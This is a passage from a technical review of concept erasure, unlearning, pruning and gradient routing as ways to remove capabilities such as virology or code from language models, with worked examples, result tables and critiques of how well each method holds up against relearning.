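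Tests like these always leave some question unasked. A mathematical guarantee would not, and Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, provide one for a model's internal representations. Let X be the vector of numbers that represents a text, and let Z be a label that nobody should be able to read from it, such as whether a biography describes a man or a woman. The condition is that the average vector is the same for every value z of the label:

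E[X | Z = z] = E[X] for every z, or equivalently Cov(X, Z) = 0

Belrose and colleagues prove that this condition holds if and only if no linear predictor of Z from X has a lower expected error than a predictor that ignores X. The proof covers every convex measure of error, including the standard ones for training linear classifiers. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) calculates the smallest linear adjustment to X, in mean squared distance, that makes the condition true.

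Their two-dimensional example has four equally likely points (x₁, x₂). Z and x₁ are independent, each either +1 or −1, and x₂ = x₁ + Z.

| Z | Original point | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) |

In the original points, a linear reader can recover Z perfectly by computing x₂ − x₁. The average point is (0, 1) when Z is +1 and (0, −1) when it is −1. LEACE replaces x₂ with x₁, which moves both averages to (0, 0). The erasure is complete in this example because each final point is equally likely to have come from either label. Setting x₂ to zero would also hide Z, but it would move the points by a mean squared distance of 2 instead of 1.

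Erasure can leave other information in real data largely intact. Belrose and colleagues took the vectors that BERT, an older language model, produces for short biographies, and erased gender from them. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. *MidSteer* (2026) extends the result to a common form of steering, in which an engineer deletes one direction from a model's internal state as it runs. If the vectors have an average of zero, equal variance in all directions and no correlation between coordinates, this deletion does exactly what LEACE does. Otherwise, the two methods may give different results.

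This is the clearest definition yet of removing a concept from inside a network. It has a target (the label), a benchmark (a predictor that gets no input) and an exactly computable measure. But it applies to the representation, not the weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the erasure step.

### Readers that the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers only linear predictors, and a different arrangement of four points shows that a nonlinear one can still recover the label. Let Z be +1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The points with each label average to (0, 0), so the condition already holds and LEACE changes nothing. Yet the product of the two coordinates always equals Z. Even a straight line can beat guessing on accuracy, since one that separates (1, −1) from the other three points classifies three of the four correctly. The theorem allows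 this because it covers only convex measures of error, and the number of mistakes is not convex.

The later layers of a neural network are nonlinear, so the model may still be able to use information that LEACE has hidden from linear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding it from every nonlinear classifier would also destroy useful information, unless the defender knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the label in encrypted form, which someone with the key could read but a defender without it would have no practical way to find.

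The guarantee also depends on the population over which one takes the averages. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, consider a hospital that shares numerical representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube. The two are associated, since doctors use tubes to treat the condition. With invented figures, suppose that 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of patients without one. Let some coordinate of the representation average a for patients with a collapsed lung and b for the others, and suppose the tube makes no difference within either group. LEACE requires the same average with and without a tube:

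0.8a + 0.2b = 0.2a + 0.8b

This is true only if a = b, and then the coordinate carries no linear information about the diagnosis. The hospital can hide the tube across all patients or among patients with the same diagnosis, but it can't do both and keep a linear signal for the diagnosis.

The problem appeared in their experiments. After LEACE, a classifier applied to the whole set of X-rays predicted tubes less well than the diagnosis alone would have, but a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. An evaluator who looked only at the whole set might have concluded that the removal was complete. He and colleagues found similar leaks with four image models on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. They worked with images, but hazardous virology is associated with ordinary virology in much the same way, and anyone using linear erasure to remove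 one would face the same choice about the other.

A claim of erasure therefore takes the form "no reader in class V can recover Z over population P". This resembles the earlier definition of a missing capability, which requires every method within a budget to fail. Enlarging V can make a true claim false, just as raising the budget can.

### Different objectives for knowledge and toxicity

The best-known methods for unlearning hazardous knowledge also alter representations, but without a guarantee of this kind. CUT, the first method in the WMDP study, brought a model close to chance on hazardous questions with little loss of general accuracy. Its successor, RMU, pushes the model's internal state M in a random direction instead of towards that of a "novice", so the first term of CUT's objective becomes

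‖M(x_f) − c·u‖²

where x_f is a hazardous text, u is the random direction and c again sets how far to push. The term that protects ordinary text, with its weight α, stays the same. The new term makes the model's state on hazardous text meaningless to its later layers. It does not require the facts themselves to leave the weights.

Atil and colleagues, who argue that knowledge and toxicity need different objectives, tried to improve on RMU for knowledge by matching only the direction of these vectors and ignoring their length. They also let training adjust α, because the best value varied widely between models. For toxicity they designed another objective. They trained a linear classifier at each of nine layers to find that layer's toxic direction dᵢ, then minimised

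Σᵢ (Mᵢ(x) · dᵢ)²

where x is a toxic text and Mᵢ(x) is the state at layer i after its last token. The sum is zero when no layer's state has any component along its toxic direction. This is close in spirit to linear erasure, although it only penalises the component and does not guarantee that other linear readers will fail.

They score each result by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how little of the unwanted ability remains, and the other measures how much general ability remains. They correct general accuracy R for guessing with the formula (R − 0.25)/0.75. A hypothetical model with 65% general accuracy that dropped to chance on hazardous questions would score only 0.53, so the values in the table represent better results than they suggest.

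| Model | Knowledge: unaltered | Knowledge: RMU | Knowledge: new objective | Toxicity: unaltered | Toxicity: RMU | Toxicity: new objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

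RMU clearly improved the score for hazardous knowledge on only one of the four models, and it never improved the score for toxicity. The new knowledge objective did better on three models but scored zero on Llama, which implies that general accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. So a method's success on one model is poor evidence that it will work on another, even one of the same size.

The toxicity results support the claim that one objective does not suit every target, though most of the gains are small. The explanation Atil and colleagues offer is less well supported. They cite tracing studies, including the one by Meng and colleagues, to argue that models hold factual knowledge in a more structured way than toxicity. But the traced location of a fact barely predicts where an edit will succeed, so it may not predict which unlearning objective will succeed either. They also measured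 the models only immediately after unlearning and didn't try to restore what was lost, so their scores can't distinguish removal from suppression.

### Whether skills also rest on removable information

If developers could remove only isolated facts, unlearning would be of limited use for safety, because many dangerous tasks require skill. Roger argues that facts and skills are less different than they seem. Writing Python requires knowing its syntax, and writing a recursive function (one that calls itself) requires knowing a certain pattern. Current models can't easily work these out from scratch, especially if they can't write down their reasoning. A developer might therefore disable a skill by making the model unlearn the facts the skill depends on.

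The LEACE paper tested how much language models rely on grammar by erasing all linear information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the input to every layer. In LLaMA-7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. In the 12-billion-weight Pythia model, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 that a predictor would have scored if it ignored context and used only how common each token was.

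So Roger seems to be right that a skill can depend on identifiable information, and that removing it disables the skill. But almost everything else the models did depended on the same information. (Some of the increase in error may come from damage to other features. An older erasure method raised LLaMA-7B's error to 3.24, so the estimate depends on how much the method damages them.) English grammar is an extreme case, since a model needs it for nearly every sentence. Removing the syntax of one programming language should do much less damage.

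Sondej and colleagues tested roughly that case when they tried to unlearn Python. Their method, MUDMAN, computes two adjustments for each weight, one that would worsen the model's Python and one that would improve its predictions of ordinary text. It changes the weight only if both adjustments would move it in the same direction. It also periodically copies the model, retrains the copy on Python, and uses the copy to determine what to unlearn next. They suspect that ordinary unlearning only deactivates the relevant parts of the network, which prevents further training from identifying and erasing them, and that retraining the copy reactivates them.

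They rejected any run in which the error on Wikipedia text rose by more than 0.05. Within that limit, on three models with 14 million to about 1 billion weights, models treated with MUDMAN were worse at Python after a fixed amount of retraining than models treated with an earlier method called TAR. Most of the advantage came from the rule about which weights to change. The result gives Roger's argument some support, because it suggests that unlearning can weaken a coding skill with little harm to ordinary English. But it doesn't show what the models lost, because the measure was average error on Python code, which would rise if a model forgot the syntax, the names of common functions or the habits of Python programmers. Since the general test was Wikipedia text, it also could not show whether the models had become worse at other programming languages.

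Some of Python's syntax is arbitrary. For example, a model that had lost the convention of beginning a function definition with "def" could not deduce it. Deeb and Roger's method for testing the removal of facts does not cover coding as a whole, but an experimenter could test the removal of such conventions in much the same way. The experimenter could invent a programming language with 200 randomly named commands, train a model on it and then unlearn all the names. If the unlearning had removed them, retraining on half of the names should not bring back the other half.

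Recursion is different because it is a general idea that also appears in mathematics and other programming languages. Removing it everywhere would damage the model's abilities in those areas too, and a stronger model might reinvent it. Removing even the arbitrary parts of a syntax offers limited protection, since a user can paste a short manual into the prompt. Roger's argument is therefore strongest for skills that depend on a lot of arbitrary detail that attackers would find hard to obtain.

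## Confining a capability to parts of the network that can be deleted

To remove a skill by erasing the facts it depends on, a developer has to know which facts those are. Deleting the part of the network that performs the skill avoids this requirement. The developer could search a trained model for the relevant neurons, or choose some weights before training and make the skill develop there. A successful search would show that an ordinary model keeps the capability somewhere separate, while success with the second method would show only that training can confine it to chosen weights.

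### Searching for the neurons behind a skill

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, introduced a simple search method called selective pruning. To prune a neuron is to set its weights to zero. The method ranks neurons by comparing how active each one is on the forget set and on the retain set:

score = A_forget / (A_retain + ε)

A is the neuron's average activation, ignoring sign, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6. One that averages 0.6 on both scores about 1, so it is deleted later. The method repeatedly deletes the highest-scoring 2% of neurons. It measures activations again after each round because other neurons sometimes take over the function of deleted ones.

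The forget set was code from GitHub, and the retain set was general text without the GitHub material. In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta with 6.7 billion weights, pruning enough to reduce accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. Pruning less reduced accuracy on code by about 35% and on general text by about 5%. So some neurons specialise in code, but deleting them also damages other abilities. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

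How well the skills separated also seemed to depend on how the model was trained. OPT's developers used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, while the developers of the Pythia model family did not. In a version of OPT with 1.3 billion weights, pruning could lower accuracy on code by up to 59.6 points more than accuracy on general text, compared with 46.2 points in a Pythia model of similar size. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make skills harder to separate, by encouraging the network to keep spare copies of them. The models differ in other ways too, so this is only a hint that training choices affect whether a capability has a removable part.

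Pochinkov and Schoots think that pruning is more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour rather than hide it. They did not test this by retraining the pruned models, because they considered retraining too costly.

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, had less success with selective pruning. They could remove school mathematics and keep Python programming, but when they tried the reverse, the models produced nonsense after losing as few as 0.01% of their neurons. This is probably because the two skills share neurons. In the small model Gemma-2b, for example, two neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords also responded to numbers.

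They therefore designed two methods that intervene while the model runs and delete nothing. The first, Neuron Adjust, records the average and spread of each neuron's input signal on the forget set and on the retain set. When a new signal looks more typical of the forget set, the method usually replaces it with one typical of the retain set. Suppose a neuron's signal averages 2 on programming questions (the forget set) and 0 on mathematics (the retain set), with a standard deviation of 1 on both. A signal of 2 is about 7.4 times as likely under the programming distribution as under the mathematics one, so the method changes it to 0 with 88% probability.

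Their other method, Key Space Detection, considers all the neurons in a layer together. If neuron i has average activation μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ on the forget set, the method checks whether its current activation vᵢ satisfies

μᵢ − ασᵢ < vᵢ < μᵢ + ασᵢ

where α sets the width of the allowed range. If every neuron is within its range, the program stops the model and prints a message that the query is not valid. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, values of α between 15 and 20 caught nearly all the mathematics questions and none of the programming ones.

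Key Space Detection lowered performance on the target skill by over 80% in most tests, and performance on other skills and general knowledge by less than 10%. Li, Sun and Weng targeted mathematics and programming together in one test on Llama-3-70B. The model's score fell from 47.5% to 8.1% on mathematics and from 61.1% to 0.5% on programming, while its MMLU score fell only from 64.9% to 64.8%.

These scores are among the best reported for any skill-unlearning method, but they measure suppression rather than removal, since anyone who has the weights can run the model without the extra step. The paper reports no attempt to restore the skills by fine-tuning, and an attacker would not need fine-tuning to recover them. The results show that a model's internal state differs reliably between programming and mathematics questions, but not that the two skills depend on different weights. The check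 may also be partly detecting differences in how the questions are worded.

### Skills that depend on other skills

A skill may be hard to isolate because it depends on others. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied this with an artificial task that let them control this dependence exactly. A small network reads a string of 0s and 1s and has to classify the number of 1s in certain positions as odd or even. Control digits at the start of the string indicate which positions to check. Each of four simple skills covers its own group of four positions, and a combined skill covers all 16.

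A network that has learned the simple skills can use them to perform the combined one. For example, if three of the four groups contain an odd number of 1s, the total is odd. Of the 40 networks that Michaud and colleagues trained on all five skills, 27 learned the combined skill within 2 billion examples. None of the 40 they trained on the combined skill alone did.

A developer could block a combined skill by leaving its simpler components out of training, even if examples of the combined skill remain. But the developer may want to keep those components, and a network that has them can learn the combined skill much more easily. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is for real skills. They point out that a self-driving car can learn to drive without first reading a broad collection of text.

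They then tested whether unrelated skills occupy separate neurons. They trained networks on two families of these skills, each with three simple skills and a combined one, and tried to keep only the first family's combined skill by deleting the neurons whose removal changed the error on that skill least. If the families had used separate neurons, this would have destroyed the second family. But even after the heaviest pruning from which the wanted skill could recover with a little retraining, the networks could often recover part of the unwanted skill too.

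How much the two families overlapped depended heavily on the random numbers used to start training. In some networks they were separate enough that pruning permanently removed the unwanted skill. Two networks with the same design and the same task can therefore differ in whether a capability has a removable part.

A further stage of training could separate the skills more reliably. Michaud and colleagues trained the networks on the wanted skill while adding a penalty to the error:

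R = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²)

Each group g contains the weights θᵢ of one neuron. If weights of 3 and 4 belong to the same neuron, the penalty is √(9 + 16), or 5. If they belong to different neurons, it is 3 + 4, or 7. The penalty therefore pushes the network to use fewer neurons. After this training, the unwanted skill did not recover at any level of pruning.

But this procedure trains the network only on the skill the developer wants to keep, so it produces a specialised model. A developer who wants a general model without one dangerous skill would have to list every other skill and train the network on them.

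Results on a real language model were less encouraging. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialise it in Python. After moderate retraining, models that had lost random neurons were about as good at Python as models that had lost the neurons scored as least important to it. At least by this scoring method, the model had no distinct set of Python neurons.

Pochinkov and Schoots found code neurons, which seems to conflict with this result, but they measured accuracy immediately after pruning, while Michaud and colleagues measured it after retraining. If some neurons are important to a skill but the rest of the network can easily replace those neurons, deleting them would cause a large drop in performance that a little retraining could reverse. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a better scoring method might separate skills more cleanly. They did not test what the pruned language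 models could still do outside Python.

### How gradient routing works

Some researchers now choose where a capability will be located before training, because searching for it afterward has worked badly. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that a model pruned to remove a concept can relearn it very quickly. They suggest this may be because the exact weights responsible are so hard to identify after training.

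An ordinary training program works out how to adjust the weights by calculating backwards, from the output to the earliest layers. Gradient routing changes this backward calculation. Let L be the error, v the output of one part of the network, and u any later part that uses v. The altered derivative, written D, is

D(v) = Σᵤ α(v,u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v

If every α is 1, training proceeds as usual. Setting an α to 0 stops the learning signal from passing through its connection. The developer can set α differently for different data, so that virology text, for example, trains one group of neurons but not another. The forward calculation stays the same, so all the neurons still help to predict the text.

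Cloud and colleagues use this to remove capabilities in three steps:

1. Expand: they add new neurons with random weights to certain layers.
2. Route: they train the model from scratch. On chosen tokens in the forget set, the original neurons in those layers learn more slowly, not at all or even in reverse, while the new neurons learn normally. Other text trains the whole network as usual.
3. Ablate: they delete the new neurons, then train the model briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

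The first test used a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the total. When all of these stories were labeled, a filtered model, trained without the labeled stories, resisted retraining best. After correcting for the damage to its general performance, the routed model resisted retraining only about as well as one treated with RMU. But when some of the forest stories were unlabeled, the routed model lost more of its ability to predict forest stories than the filtered model did, and more of this loss remained after retraining on 64 forest stories. Routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

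### Why unlabelled text goes to the same place

If a filter misses a forest story, the whole network learns from it. Routing can still limit how much the rest of the network learns from a missed story, through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. The labelled stories train the new neurons to predict text about forests. Those neurons also respond to unlabelled forest stories and help predict them. This leaves less error for the other neurons to correct, so they learn less about forests.

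A comparison with another design, DEMix, supports this explanation. DEMix sends labelled forest stories through one block of neurons and all other stories through another. Unlabelled forest stories never reach the forest block, so that block cannot absorb them. Deleting the forest block made the model worse at forest stories only when every forest story had a label.

Absorption can also extend beyond the chosen topic. In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed the learning signal for the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. This helps when labels are incomplete, but developers don't fully control how much related knowledge ends up in the part to be deleted.

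### The virology experiment

Cloud and colleagues also applied routing to virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights. They chose 20 tokens, including "virus", "vaccine", "DNA" and "cell", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted those neurons and repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general web text. They then tried to restore the virology capability by retraining the model on two examples from the WMDP biology forget set. The table shows how far the prediction error was above its original level.

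| Test text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology forget set | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| The same text, ignoring the 20 routed tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Deletion at first did more damage to general text than to biology, so the deleted neurons were used for much more than virology. The evidence for localisation is that the model then recovered almost fully on general text but less fully on biology. If the errors are in nats, the usual unit, the rise of 0.182 on biology means about 20% higher perplexity, compared with 3% for general text. Ignoring the routed tokens made little difference, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

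This is evidence that routing can localise part of a subject in a language model of moderate size, but it is a weak test of removal. The attack used only two examples, and Cloud and colleagues had no filtered model of this size for comparison. They measured prediction error, not whether the model could answer questions, and tokens such as "DNA" and "cell" cover much of ordinary biology.

### Selective gradient masking

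In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It reserves a few weights in every layer for the target subject and treats training text in three ways.

| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
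| Unlabelled | All | All |

Training on other subjects with the reserved weights switched off teaches the rest of the network to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Unlike the earlier version of routing, this one calculates all the learning signals normally and discards the unwanted ones just before they would change a weight. Shilov and colleagues found that this version did less damage to other abilities and let less of the target subject into the rest of the network.

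To measure the effect of labelling errors, they trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. They define leakage as

leakage = equivalent tokens / unlabelled target tokens

The equivalent tokens are the amount of Spanish an ordinary model would need in its training data to be as good at Spanish as the model is after deletion. In one run, a model with 64 million weights was trained on data that included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage is the second amount of Spanish divided by the first, or about 0.7%. For a filter it is always 100%, because the whole network learns from any Spanish that gets through.

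Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Shilov and colleagues also tested the absorption explanation directly by giving a trained model Spanish text without masking. The reserved weights received much stronger learning signals from this text, in proportion to their size, than the other weights did. This is good evidence for absorption, although languages are unusually easy to tell apart.

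### Masking compared with narrow and broad filters

Their more realistic experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which made natural errors, and articles on other subjects such as medicine could also contain biology. They compared masking with a narrow filter, which removed only the articles labelled as biology (3.7% of the text), and a broad filter, which also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

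At any given level of error on general topics, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. To make the differences easier to interpret, Shilov and colleagues converted each final error into a compute penalty, the share of its training computation that an unfiltered model could skip and still reach the same error.

| Test subject | Narrow filter | Broad filter | Selective gradient masking |
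|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95–96% | 95–96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General topics | −10% | −15% | 5% |

A high penalty is desirable for biology but undesirable for other topics. The filtered models have negative penalties on general topics because the computation saved on biology was used to train them on more text about other subjects. The masked model had a penalty of 5% on general topics (6% elsewhere in the paper), so switching from the narrow filter to masking would raise the penalty by more than 5 percentage points.

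Masking removed more biology than the broad filter did, and damaged neighbouring subjects less. Its advantage over the narrow filter is less clear, because it removed more biology but also much more medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Absorption may have caused some of that damage, if the reserved weights took in neighbouring subjects much as the "California" number took in Oregon. A developer who cares a lot about medicine might reasonably prefer the narrow filter.

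### Relearning biology

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned every weight of each model on equal amounts of biology text and other text, until the model predicted biology text as well as the original unfiltered model did.

| Model | Steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU applied after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Narrow filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Broad filter | 350 | 92 million |
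| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

With the broadly filtered model as the comparison, the restoration ratio is about 1 for the masked model and about 0.14 for the RMU model. Masking therefore meets Google DeepMind's standard for complete removal in this experiment. Relearning also took a substantial amount of training, about two-thirds as many tokens as the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the original training set.

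Part of this resistance may come from general damage, because the masked model started with a higher error on general topics than either filtered model. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training filtered models early, so that their general error matched the masked model's, and then fine-tuned them. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the masked model recovered at the same rate as the model with the narrow filter. So masking resists retraining about as well as filtering, but the experiment gives little reason to think it does better.

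All these results concern prediction error in very small models. Shilov and colleagues judged their models too small to give meaningful results on the WMDP benchmark, and they expect that the masked models can still use dangerous information that a user puts in the prompt.

### Whether biology was already separate

The masked model's performance before deletion suggests that ordinary training on biology text improves a model partly by adjusting weights that other subjects also use. With the strictest masking, the undeleted model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, even though it still had its reserved weights and had trained on all the biology text. It could use everything the other weights had learned from other subjects, but labelled biology text could not adjust those weights. When Shilov and colleagues let biology text adjust some of the shared weights, the undeleted model became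 much better at biology, and deletion still removed much of the biology it had learned.

If ordinary training already kept biology in a small group of its own weights, confining it to such a group should have caused only a small penalty. The large penalty suggests that models normally learn biology partly by adjusting weights that serve other subjects too. Another possible explanation is that the reserved part was too small, with one of 32 attention heads (units that move information between tokens) and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. Either way, the experiment gives no reason to think that an ordinary model keeps biology in a separate group of weights.

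Routing therefore counters one form of the claim that a model has nothing separate to delete. Shilov and colleagues confined a capability to a separate part of the network, and deleting that part gave a result close to that of a model trained on filtered data. But this doesn't show that capabilities can be removed from a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way. To use routing for what a model learns in pretraining, a developer has to choose the target capability, label enough of the data and then pay for a new training run.

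### Modules in larger models

Later work has made the separate parts easier to switch on and off. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. If h is the input to a layer's neurons, the output is

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …

E₁ is the main block of neurons, which is always on. Each of the other terms is a module, and its m is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off. Virology text always trains the virology module, and in the main experiment it also trained the rest of the network half the time. A provider could turn on the virology module for verified researchers and leave it off for everyone else, the kind of access control that Wybitul proposed. A developer could also delete the module before publishing the weights.

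Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With different modules turned on or off, the model came close to the performance of five separate filtered models, with about a fifth of the training compute. When they fine-tuned it on about 0.5 million tokens of a removed subject, it resisted recovery about as well as the filtered models did. The same fine-tuning mostly undid the effect of an unlearning method applied after training. But 0.5 million tokens is about 1% of what the original training set contained on each subject, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger fine-tuning attack to restore some of the capability even in filtered models.

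A simpler approach did equally well when every document had a label. It trains a model on general text alone, freezes the weights, and then teaches each restricted subject to an adapter, a small set of additional weights. Deleting the adapter returns the model to its earlier state. A capability can therefore be made separable by teaching it last and storing it in separate weights. Modules worked better when a user needed several subjects at once, because combining adapters generally worsened performance.

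Modules also worked better when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues score a model by its compute ratio, the fraction of ordinary training after which an unfiltered model would have predicted the text equally well, so a lower score on the removed subjects is better. With labels on only half the data, the model with modules scored 0.60 on those subjects, while filtering and adapters both scored 0.85. Even complete removal would not bring the score to zero, because general knowledge of language helps predict any subject. In an experiment on children's stories, filtered models scored 0.65 on a topic that had been removed from their training data.

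In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened with size, and modules followed the same pattern. Larger models also appeared more resistant to fine-tuning. But Roland and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same 0.5 million tokens, which was less relative to the larger models' training data. The trend therefore doesn't show that a determined attacker would find larger models harder to restore. They also ran only one experiment of each kind at 2 billion weights and above, and did not test whether later stages such as instruction training would weaken the separation.

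The newest work, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026), applies routing after pretraining by directing learning into adapters on a frozen pretrained model. Its experiments use models with up to 8 billion weights for reinforcement learning and up to 32 billion for supervised fine-tuning. The labels come from monitors with systematic blind spots, a more realistic error than labels missing at random. Because the pretrained weights never change, deleting an adapter can remove only what the later training added, and not, for example, knowledge of virology learned in pretraining.

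### Capabilities that overlap

Routing makes a capability easier to delete, but it can't confine two capabilities to separate parts of the network if one needs the other. Cloud and colleagues note that knowledge of biology includes much of what someone would need to build a biological weapon. They suggest that routing might isolate a smaller part of that knowledge than a filter could, though they accept that removing one capability may unavoidably harm others closely tied to it. Roland and colleagues likewise say that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

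These experiments targeted languages, topics and academic subjects, which developers can label at least approximately with keywords or a classifier. None tried to remove the ability to carry out a long dangerous task. Developers can't label a forget set for attack planning in the same way. They could route documents about past attacks into a module and then delete the module, but the model would keep the general planning skills it learned from the rest of its training data.
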